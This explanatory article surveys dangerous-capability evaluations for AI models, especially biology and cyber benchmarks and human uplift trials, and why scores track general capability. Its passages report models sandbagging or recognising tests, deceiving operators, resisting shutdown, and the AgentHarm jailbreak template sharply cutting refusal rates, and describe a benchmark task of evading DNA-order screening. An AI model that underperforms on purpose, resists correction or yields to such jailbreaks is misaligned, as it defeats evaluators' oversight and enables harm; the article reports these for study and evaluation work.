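# Dangerous-capability evaluations and why their scores track general AI capability

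## What dangerous-capability tests measure and how they differ from safety tests

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, even if it normally wouldn't. These evaluations usually cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability to act or do AI research without human involvement. Large AI developers and some independent organisations run them before a model is released, and the results help companies decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what safeguards.

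A safety-property benchmark measures how a model behaves, such as whether it answers honestly or refuses harmful requests, and a higher score is supposed to mean a safer model. On a dangerous-capability evaluation, such as a test of weapons knowledge, a higher score means more potential for harm. Both produce percentages, and developers commonly report both under the heading of safety.

A model that ranks high on a general capability index will usually rank high on dangerous-capability tests too. Researchers compute such an index, a single number summarising a model's ability at ordinary work, from its results on many benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, programming and reading. For the most part, dangerous-capability scores ought to track general capability in this way.

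### Capability, propensity, safeguard and access

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, define a model as having a capability if it would usually succeed when it tries, barring unfavourable circumstances. A propensity is what a model tends to do when it is able to do several things. Their example of a capability without the propensity is a model that can instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon but refrains. The opposite case is common among small models, which may comply with a request for such instructions but produce nonsense.

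A safeguard is a measure that keeps users from reaching a dangerous capability. Some safeguards change a propensity, as when a developer trains the model on examples of refusals until it tends to decline harmful requests. Others leave the model unchanged, such as a separate classifier that scans questions and answers and blocks some of them. Both kinds leave the capability in place. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety strategy, that removing a dangerous capability outright would be ideal but has "so far remained elusive technically". They also point to evidence that fine-tuning (further training) easily strips the safeguards from a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) someone has published or stolen.

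The danger a model poses therefore depends a good deal on who has access to it, even when its underlying capability stays the same. Suppose a model is very strong in virology. Inside the company, evaluators may work with a "helpful-only" version that never went through refusal training. The public uses the model through a website, with refusals and a filter in place. A vetted vaccine laboratory might get a version with the filter relaxed. If the weights leak, anyone with the skill to fine-tune a model can undo the refusals. The danger also depends on what the model itself can access. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a 2024 literature review, gives the example of internet access, which makes a model more capable in various ways, including of causing harm, and so calls for different and probably stricter testing.

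In 2025, several companies released new models with added safeguards after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). The safeguards were meant to reduce risk and did not lower the models' capability. For this reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats capabilities as a key risk factor but only "an imperfect proxy for risk".

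Propensity matters even when no user has bad intentions. A model might deceive its operators or resist correction to pursue a goal nobody gave it. Shah and colleagues call such harm misalignment when the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and distinguish it from misuse, where a person directs the harm. Filters on users' requests do little to stop a model that acts harmfully unprompted.

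### How the two kinds of evaluation separated

Before 2023, evaluations of models' social effects dealt mostly with issues such as bias, toxicity, truthfulness and the recitation of copyrighted text. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed adding tests for harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It divided these tests into dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure a model's ability to cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations, which measure its propensity to do so.

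"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is under test) and self-proliferation (its ability to copy itself and acquire resources). The list leaves out generically useful abilities such as browsing the internet and understanding text, though the paper describes these as relevant too. Its alignment list includes behaviours such as seeking power, resisting shutdown and colluding with other AI systems, as well as whether a model resists malicious users who try to access its dangerous capabilities. A refusal rate is therefore an alignment result under this scheme, even though it measures how a safeguard works.

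Shevlane and colleagues offered a rule of thumb for combining the two kinds of test, which is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if it is capable of causing extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Developers who follow this rule assume the worst about the model's propensity and safeguards, so capability is the only unknown. The rule also explains why capability testing comes first in practice, since a developer who can show that a model lacks the dangerous capability has much less left to prove.

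They expected alignment to be harder to evaluate than dangerous capabilities. If a model says in a test that it does not object to being shut down, that is little evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity to avoid shutdown. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young raise the same objection to a large class of current benchmarks, which describe a scenario in a few sentences and have the model pick a response. An agent, which is a model connected to tools it can act with, receives a stream of emails, files and messages in which nobody has spelled out the moral choice. They concede that it is still an open empirical question whether the questionnaire answers carry over to that setting. That question concerns the validity of propensity tests, and dangerous-capability tests have different weaknesses.

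The evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. The first broad application of dangerous-capability evaluations came in 2024, when Mary Phuong and her colleagues tested Google's Gemini models. Shah and colleagues describe that suite as covering persuasion, cyber, self-proliferation and self-reasoning. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, counts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as a fifth domain. Phuong and her colleagues divided agents' tasks into milestones, so that a model that got halfway scored higher than one that failed at the start.

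By 2025, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind were using a narrower definition, in which a dangerous-capability evaluation aims to assess whether an AI system is "approaching (or surpassing) a given capability threshold that unlocks severe harm". A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will add protections. The evaluation measures performance on proxy tasks because the real task often can't be tested directly. For example, evaluators can't let an amateur build a bioweapon to see whether the model helps, so they might give the model a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. Other proxies include free-form questions marked by a human, tasks for agents, and uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

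Shah and colleagues also distinguish dangerous-capability evaluations, which show whether mitigations are necessary, from red teaming, in which testers try to break through the mitigations to see whether they are sufficient.

### Why the scores should rise with general capability

Harmful work requires the same skills as ordinary work. An attacker looking for a flaw in a program reads code, forms a hypothesis, runs a tool and interprets the output, and so does an engineer who wants to repair it. Troubleshooting a failed virus culture takes the same laboratory knowledge whether the aim is a vaccine or a weapon. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), who build dangerous-capability tests, say a basic difficulty of the work is that the capabilities they want to measure are intertwined and hard to separate.

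The connection between general and dangerous capabilities is clearest at the extremes. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives GPT-2, a language model from the 2010s, as an example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe. By contrast, a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would likely have some dangerous capabilities. For example, it could probably copy itself across the internet at a profit.

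Item response theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, gives the expectation a mathematical form. In the standard two-parameter model, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, set it out, the probability that a test-taker succeeds at an item is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the item separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. With a = 1 and b = 2, a model of ability 0 succeeds about 12% of the time, a model of ability 2 succeeds half the time, and a model of ability 4 succeeds about 88% of the time. Because a is always positive, the chance of success rises with ability. If the ability behind a harmful task grows along with general ability, scores on that task must also grow.

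Propensities behave differently, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues model success on a propensity item as the product of two such curves, one rising and one falling, which makes success likely only within an ideal band. In their example, a model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 (expected value $15) and a 1% chance of $500 (expected value $5). A model that is too risk-averse takes the $10, a reckless one tries for the $500, and only a moderate one picks the $30 option, which has the highest expected value. There is no general reason to expect a more capable model to be nearer the middle of the band, though in their experiments capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did alone.

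A dangerous-capability evaluation also serves as a warning, so its scores need to rise as models become more capable. If they stayed flat from GPT-2 to systems that do professional work, the evaluation would be failing as a warning. Gekker and colleagues point out that an evaluation can lead to a risky decision if it misses a dangerous capability at a critical level, while one that is too strict constrains useful models and eventually erodes trust in the test. Shevlane and colleagues recommended a wide range of difficulty, so that evaluators can follow a model's progress well before it becomes dangerous.

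They also wrote that dangerous-capability results "will often correlate with the model's overall capabilities", so a developer who sees a rival's results could learn that it is falling behind and cut corners on safety to catch up. They suggested that developers reporting to each other could rely more on alignment results and disclose only when a model had passed certain high capability thresholds.

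There are exceptions to this pattern, and some are deliberate. For example, a developer can filter hazardous biology out of the training data to try to make a model that is weak in that field but strong in general. Other exceptions are measurement errors. The curve above assumes that the model tries to do well on the test. A model that refuses, or that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms, will score below its ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

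### Four questions for sorting a benchmark

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Four questions do better:

1. What would raise the score?
2. Which direction is good?
3. Were safeguards on or off?
4. Would a weak model do well, in the sense of getting a result that passes for safe?

In virology, for example, three different measurements can all appear in a report as "virology safety". Evaluators can measure a model's accuracy on hard laboratory questions, as the Virology Capabilities Test does. They can count how often it refuses dual-use questions, whose answers serve both legitimate research and weapons work. Or they can pair harmful prompts with benign ones and give credit for refusing the harmful ones and answering the benign ones.

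| | Accuracy on laboratory questions | Refusal of dual-use questions | Harmful and benign prompts in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What raises the score? | Knowledge of virology, better reasoning | More refusals of any kind | Telling harmful requests from harmless ones |
| Which direction is good? | Lower is safer | Higher, up to a point | Higher |
| Safeguards on or off? | Off | On | On |
| Would a weak model do well? | Yes, and rightly | Yes, if it refuses everything | No |

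Accuracy on laboratory questions is a measure of dangerous capability. A low score is reassuring when it reflects a weak model, which has little to offer an attacker, but safeguards can also lower the score. Suppose a model could answer 60% of the questions correctly but refuses half of them at random, and the evaluator marks refusals as wrong. The model would score 30%, which the evaluator could mistake for a lack of knowledge. A refusal-corrected score, which counts accuracy only on the questions the model did not refuse, would restore the 60% in this case, but not if the model refused mainly the questions it knows best. Shah and colleagues argue that, to put an upper bound on risk, evaluators should test models without mitigations that suppress their capabilities.

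The refusal rate on dual-use questions is a very poor measure of capability. A model that knows no virology and answers every question wrongly has a refusal rate of zero, even though its answers are useless to an attacker, while a highly capable model that refuses everything scores 100%. Shah and colleagues call refusing all requests the trivial solution to harmlessness, and reject it because it gives up on helpfulness. Since many people who ask dual-use questions are students and vaccine researchers, the ideal refusal rate falls in a band below 100%.

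Pairing harmful virology prompts with benign ones prevents a model from scoring well by refusing everything. With 100 of each, a model that refuses everything scores 50%, and so does a model that refuses nothing. To do better, the model has to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, which requires some understanding of virology. The score may well rise with general capability, even though this is a proper test of behaviour. That isn't a defect in itself, but a developer could present an improvement in general understanding as an improvement in safety, a practice known as safetywashing, unless the report separates the two.

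### AgentHarm, where refusal and incompetence look alike

Some benchmarks are hard to classify as either dangerous-capability tests or safety tests. *AgentHarm* (2024), by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives agents harmful tasks to carry out over several steps using tools. Its main result is a harm score between 0 and 1. According to *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), each task has its own marking scheme, which a language model judge uses to award the agent's finished output full or partial credit. A separate judge checks every message from the agent for refusals, because an agent may call a tool or two before it declines. A single refusal marks the whole task as refused.

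So what does the harm score measure? Greater skill with tools raises it, and so does a greater willingness to comply. *Differential Harm Propensity* itself gives both readings within a paragraph: the score stands for the propensity for harmful behaviour, and it is intended to reflect the agent's ability to complete the task. If refused tasks earn roughly nothing, the relation is

harm score ≈ (1 − refusal rate) × score on the tasks not refused.

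A harm score of 13.5% can therefore come from a skilled agent that refuses 85% of the tasks, or from a clumsy one that refuses none but fails nearly all. The two agents call for different responses, because better tools or a later upgrade would make the clumsy agent more harmful, while a single successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets around refusal training) would give the skilled one a high score.

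The experiments include such a jailbreak, a reusable template that the attacker wraps around each request. The results for three 2024 models were as follows.

| Model | Harm score | Refusal rate | Harm score with template | Refusal rate with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.4% | 56.1% | 3.5% |

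Without the template, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro look about equally safe, and their high refusal rates suggest that incompetence is not the main reason. With the template, their results differ. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused almost nothing but still missed 44 points out of 100. Refusals can account for at most 3.5 of those points, and the rest reflect weaker performance, some loss of ability under the attack, or strict marking.

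To tell these apart, Andriushchenko and colleagues also gave the agents benign tasks, which they almost never refused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82% on these tasks and 81.9% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse under the jailbreak template. GPT-4o scored 89.9% and 84.2%. The jailbreak barely reduced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's skill and reduced GPT-4o's only a little. The benchmark gives a fair estimate of capability only when the harm score is read alongside the benign score.

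Later users of the benchmark have kept the parts separate. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), which compares defences for agents, reports scores and refusal rates for harmful and benign tasks side by side. Every defence it tested led agents to refuse more benign tasks, and much of the fall in benign scores came from those refusals, with failed attempts playing a smaller part. The paper also combines the results in a single figure, the harmonic mean of the benign score B and one minus the harm score H:

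HS = 2B(1 − H) / (B + 1 − H).

An agent that refuses everything has B = 0 and gets zero. An incompetent agent with B = 0.10 and H = 0.05 gets only 0.18, despite its low harm score. The metric works well for comparing defences on the same model, but it is less informative about safety across different models, because B measures ordinary competence and raises the result as models improve.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveys 40 behavioural benchmarks, including AgentHarm, and finds that many benchmarks in the field score safety alone, without checking whether the agent can do useful work. Li, Fung and colleagues also ran twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, was 0.10, which gives no evidence that the benchmarks rank models alike. Some disagreement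 is to be expected, because four benchmarks are a small sample and they cover three different kinds of risk. Still, a model's rank on one of these benchmarks should not be taken as its rank on safety in general.

### Capabilities and propensities in the EU code

European regulators have written the distinction into their guidance. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is voluntary and addresses providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026.

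An appendix to the code lists capabilities and propensities separately as possible sources of large-scale risk. The fourteen capabilities include offensive cyber capabilities; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities; autonomous operation; evading human oversight; and automating AI research. The ten propensities include misalignment with human intent, "hallucinating", discriminatory bias, lawlessness and harmful resistance to having goals modified. Another thirteen entries cover what the model can access and the setting in which people use it, including its tools, the release strategy, the level of human oversight and how easily an adversary could remove the guardrails.

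The division between capabilities and propensities is imperfect. The capabilities include learning new tasks, using tools and handling images and audio as well as text, which are general abilities that every developer is trying to improve. "Lack of performance reliability" is listed as a propensity, though a model may be unreliable simply because it is not very capable.

The code is more exact about testing, where it treats a model's capabilities and the strength of its safeguards as separate results. Evaluation teams should have access to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version if one exists, and enough engineering support to catch refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". Under a different heading, companies must also test how well their mitigations hold up against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks.

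The code also lets a company skip some of its duties for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the old model's, within a negligible margin of error. The provision also allows minor increases in capabilities, so the relevant benchmarks must be tests of capability. The same rule would favour the less honest model if it were applied to an honesty benchmark. Capability scores don't measure propensities, affordances or safety mitigations, and a further condition is that the company knows of no difference in these that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

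## Biological tests: from laboratory questions to human trials

Researchers test the biological capabilities of AI models in three main ways. They ask a model written questions, give it practical work to do on a computer, or run uplift trials, in which people attempt a task with or without the model's help. Developers can run a question set on every new model, but answering questions is very different from causing harm. Uplift trials more closely resemble a real attack, in which a person would try to use the model's advice. But they are slow, and the largest so far took eight weeks and 153 participants.

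The three forms depend on general capability to different degrees. A model needs only knowledge and reasoning to answer a question, and both tend to improve with every generation. The result of a trial also depends on what the user thinks to ask, whether they notice the model's mistakes, and how skilled they are with their hands.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about problems that come up in virology laboratories. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, published it in 2025 with the Center for AI Safety. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks which of several factors the researcher should change. Virologists wrote the questions to cover tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by working in a laboratory and seldom write down. They also tried to choose problems whose answers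 are not on the internet.

In the format SecureBio recommends, the model sees four to ten statements and must select all the true ones and no false ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right about one time in 16, and a ten-statement question less than one time in 1,000. Ho and Berg (2025), who reviewed biological tests for the research group Epoch AI in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, note that this format is harder for models than picking a single answer or writing one out. A score of 40% on the VCT is therefore more impressive than 40% on an ordinary multiple-choice test.

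For a human baseline, SecureBio gave expert virologists questions from their own sub-areas. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1%. This score doesn't measure how often virologists solve problems in their own laboratories, because the time was short and partly correct answers earned no credit. According to Ho and Berg, the questions are also so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on.

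Models soon passed this baseline. SecureBio's Bryce Cai reported in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (2025) that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, matched the median virologist. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts on questions in their own fields. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports a score of about 52% for a 2026 frontier model. SecureBio reports that a newer model, tested before release, beat every other model it had tested on the VCT.

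Models seem to acquire much of the knowledge tested by the VCT along with general capability, though a virologist needs years of specialised work to learn it. For a human, general education and a search engine are far from enough to score well. Novices who could search the internet but not use AI scored only 5.1% in a 2026 trial. But o3 is a general-purpose model, and its predecessors improved at virology while they were improving at most other things. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, a 2025 study of 27 models, found that the top score on the text-only part of the VCT had risen more than fourfold in about three years. Cai also says that trends in biology line up with those in other domains. The test covers knowledge about bench work and requires no manual skill.

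### ABC-Bench

Preparing an experiment is harder than answering a question about one. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gives a model software tools and asks it for a finished piece of work. The three tasks are to design DNA fragments that a commercial supplier could make and a laboratory could join together, to redesign fragments to get past the checks suppliers use to catch dangerous orders, and to write code for a robot that measures and mixes liquids. Each model attempts each task ten times, and a program marks the results.

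Liu and colleagues compared the models with biologists who had a doctorate or equivalent experience, including at least a year of molecular biology and two years of Python programming. The biologists earned $200 per task and had up to five hours for each. They averaged 33% on fragment design, 22% on evading the checks and 20% on the robot task. They spent 175 hours on about 36 attempts, which suggests that most used nearly all their time and might have scored higher with more.

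Every model that answered a task did better on it than the median expert, and this was true of all three tasks. Several models refused the screening task, so they have no score on it. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on fragment design, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores on the robot task.

Much of the models' lead comes from programming. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that they outpaced the experts most consistently in coding. The two tasks with perfect scores also draw on published protocols and well-documented software. Models did worst at evading the checks, a task with no published method, and the experts were most competitive there. SecureBio suggests that this task may be the more relevant one for biosecurity. A model could raise its ABC-Bench score by getting better at coding, without learning any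 more biology.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the code would work in a real laboratory. In June 2025 they had o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model, write scripts for a liquid-handling robot. A human assistant gave the model a commercial kit's instructions and photographs of the robot's deck, and passed back any error messages. Sequencing confirmed that all three runs produced the intended DNA. The model did better here than in simulation, where it didn't always check its own work. Still, this was only three runs of a routine procedure, and the researchers did not try the other two tasks in the laboratory.

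Developers have since added more open-ended tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several of OpenAI's. Bio-Probe asks the model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model can't have seen these results in training, but with only 21, each one is worth almost five percentage points. EUREKA-Bench asks the model to invent methods for computational biology and grades their accuracy and novelty separately. In a third test, the model completes as much of a simulated laboratory workflow as it can on its own. These abilities would be just as useful to a drug company, so they are hard to separate from general skill at research.

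### How scores have risen, and which questions still separate models

SecureBio's public dashboard shows its results for nine companies over more than three years, on over a dozen measures. SecureBio runs each test with identical settings so that the scores are comparable. The dashboard's Bio Capabilities Index combines a model's results on several biology benchmarks into one number, using the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of general capability.

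SecureBio reports in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that the Bio Capabilities Index has risen clearly over successive generations of models. Some newer models score below older ones in the same family because they refuse more questions. The overall rise may not be specific to biology, because an index of this kind reflects whatever its benchmarks have in common. If better reasoning and coding improve results on all of them, the index rises even if specialist knowledge stays the same.

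An average score can also hide which questions caused it to rise. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined this with item response theory in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a report for the research institute RAND. The previous section used that theory to predict a model's chance of success from its ability and an item's difficulty. Analysts can also start from a table of which models got which items right and estimate the models' abilities and the items' difficulties together, along with how sharply each item separates strong models from weak ones.

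Suppose two models have abilities of 2 and 3, and a, the sharpness of each item, is 1. On an easy item of difficulty −2, the formula gives them success rates of 98.2% and 99.3%, so an evaluator would need thousands of attempts to tell the models apart. On an item of difficulty 2.5, the rates are 38% and 62%, and the evaluator would need far fewer. An item far too hard for both models is as uninformative as one that is far too easy.

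Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks no longer give useful information about current models, though a smaller group still distinguishes between them. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks, which in theory matter most for real-world risk.

A benchmark's average can therefore understate recent progress. If models already get 80 of a test's 100 questions right every time, and a new model raises the success rate on the other 20 from 30% to 60%, the total rises only from 86% to 92%. The small gain makes the test look nearly saturated, even though the new model is twice as likely to answer the hard questions correctly. Those questions may not predict danger, however, because their relevance rests on a theory about how an attack would proceed.

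Removing the uninformative questions would also make testing cheaper. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applied the method to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, answered by 192 models, and predicted a model's performance from 1–3% of the questions.

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them, but developers do not always use the word this way. Ho and Berg point out that the model card for Claude 4 called the VCT saturated because the model had passed the expert baseline. The best score at the time was 43.8%, which left plenty of room for stronger models to stand out. Ho and Berg did judge two other widely used tests, LAB-Bench (general biology questions) and WMDP (multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge), to be largely saturated by June 2025.

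### What the benchmarks leave out

Ho and Berg reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their biological testing. Benchmarks, which they define as closed questions with automatic marking, made up four of Anthropic's ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, two of OpenAI's four for o3 and o4-mini, and four of Google DeepMind's five for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ho and Berg found no published biological results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

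They mainly argue that these benchmarks are much better at ruling danger out than at establishing it. A model that does badly probably adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because the questions leave out so much of the real work. For example, one part of LAB-Bench asks the model to find artificial errors inserted into published protocols, when an attacker could just look up the correct protocol.

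Ho and Berg then consider two objections from people who doubt that language models could lead to biological weapons. First, these people argue that laboratory work takes physical skill, which people learn by doing and can't get from text. Second, they argue that the equipment and supplies for making a virus are expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. Existing evaluations barely tested either obstacle. But Ho and Berg aren't sure how strong the objections are, because many people already have access to laboratories and the virologists they cite do not single out physical skill as the most important obstacle.

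Outsiders could hardly interpret the evaluations that were not benchmarks. In one trial, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and Anthropic compared the scores of those who used Claude Opus 4 with the scores of those who had only the internet. Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the internet-only score, which was 25%. If scores stop at 100%, no group could exceed four times the internet-only score. The group using Claude scored 2.53 times as high, or about 63% if the baseline is the same. Anthropic had not published the marking scheme or the range of possible scores, so Ho and Berg could not say how close to dangerous this result was.

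They concluded that the evaluations gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4, since the evidence couldn't rule out the danger either. They wrote that researchers would probably need trials in physical laboratories to reduce the uncertainty.

### Trials on a computer

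*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the published uplift trials, most of which are small. These are the main trials from 2025 and 2026 that measured people's performance on biological tasks rather than their written plans.

| Trial | Participants | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
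| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory | Trend in favour of AI, but too small to be conclusive |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer | 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer |
| Active Site, run in 2025 and published in 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the computer trial, which used eight sets of tasks, including the VCT and parts of ABC-Bench. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with a scientific or technical background did longer coding tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI. Participants with AI could use several models at once, and the longest tasks allowed up to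 13 hours.

Zhang and colleagues write that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is a ratio of the odds of being right, which overstates the change in accuracy. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times, which is still a large effect. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, above the experts' 22.2%.

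Much of this uplift came from the models' own ability. On many of the tasks, a model working alone did better than a novice using one. On a test of molecular biology, for example, novices scored 25.3% with AI, while the models scored 49.2% alone. Participants missed some of the models' knowledge because they asked the wrong things or did not trust a correct answer. A more capable model could therefore produce more uplift, but so could better training for its users.

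AI made no clear difference on one set of tasks, a long virology exercise in which novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. The organisers had given everybody the paper the exercise was based on, and Zhang and colleagues think this removed the need to search the literature, where AI might have helped most. Participants also inevitably knew whether they were using AI, so their expectations may have affected how hard they tried.

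### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) came closest to what Ho and Berg had asked for. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The staff who judged their results didn't know who had used AI.

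The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The trial was designed for higher success rates, and with so few completions it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

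The more detailed measures slightly favoured AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a small decrease in success to a considerable increase. The increase is probably smaller than the one on the computer, where accuracy rose about three and a half times.

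This supports Ho and Berg's caution about benchmarks. The participants had access to models that outscored expert virologists on the VCT, but most still could not finish the work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle cells better than text does. People who used AI more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less.

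A later analysis by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans et al., 2026), makes the result less reassuring. It examined the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Before assembling anything, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original study recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who ordered materials had ordered the correct ones, but many had ordered other pieces as well. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used a combination of pieces and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

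Of the 48 people who ordered materials and failed, 31 had already made a wrong choice on paper, though some of them might also have failed at the bench. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) that the original figures imply. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. If so, limited model capability was part of what held the novices back in 2025, and it should hold novices back less as models improve.

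Others at SecureBio question how much protection a lack of laboratory experience offers. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial's results give this argument some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive without a teacher or AI, which Hong and colleagues had not expected. But cell culture was the easy part, and almost nobody completed all three core tasks. The trial also supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, so it couldn't test Ho and Berg's point about equipment.

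No published trial of this size has yet repeated the laboratory work with 2026 models, and some developers still rely on planning exercises. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Reflection compared its own model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, rather than comparing AI with the internet. This measures what Beam's release would add to the help already available, so a small difference could mean that both models help a lot or that neither does. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

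The University of Virginia's School of Data Science announced a larger effort in *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026). Turner and his colleagues will use the grant to study how closely benchmark scores track what people can do in a real laboratory.

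## Cyber tests: from security puzzles to simulated networks

Evaluators can test hacking more directly than weapons-making. A model can attack real software on an isolated computer without harming anyone, and a program can usually check whether the attack worked. Most cyber tests use knowledge questions, puzzles, known flaws in real software, or exercises on simulated networks.

### What the model has to do

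The simplest cyber tests are knowledge questions. WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge mentioned in the previous section, has a cybersecurity part with four answers to each question, so random guessing scores about 25%. These questions test what a model knows about security, but not whether it can break into a system. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiles about fifteen cyber benchmarks, none of which is a knowledge quiz.

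Capture-the-flag puzzles come from hacking competitions. The organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a system with a deliberate weakness, and a player solves the puzzle by retrieving it. Cybench, the best-known set, takes 40 puzzles from four professional-level competitions. A model's score is the share it solves in a single attempt without hints. For a human comparison, Cybench also gives the time the first team took to solve each puzzle in competition, which was almost 25 hours for the hardest.

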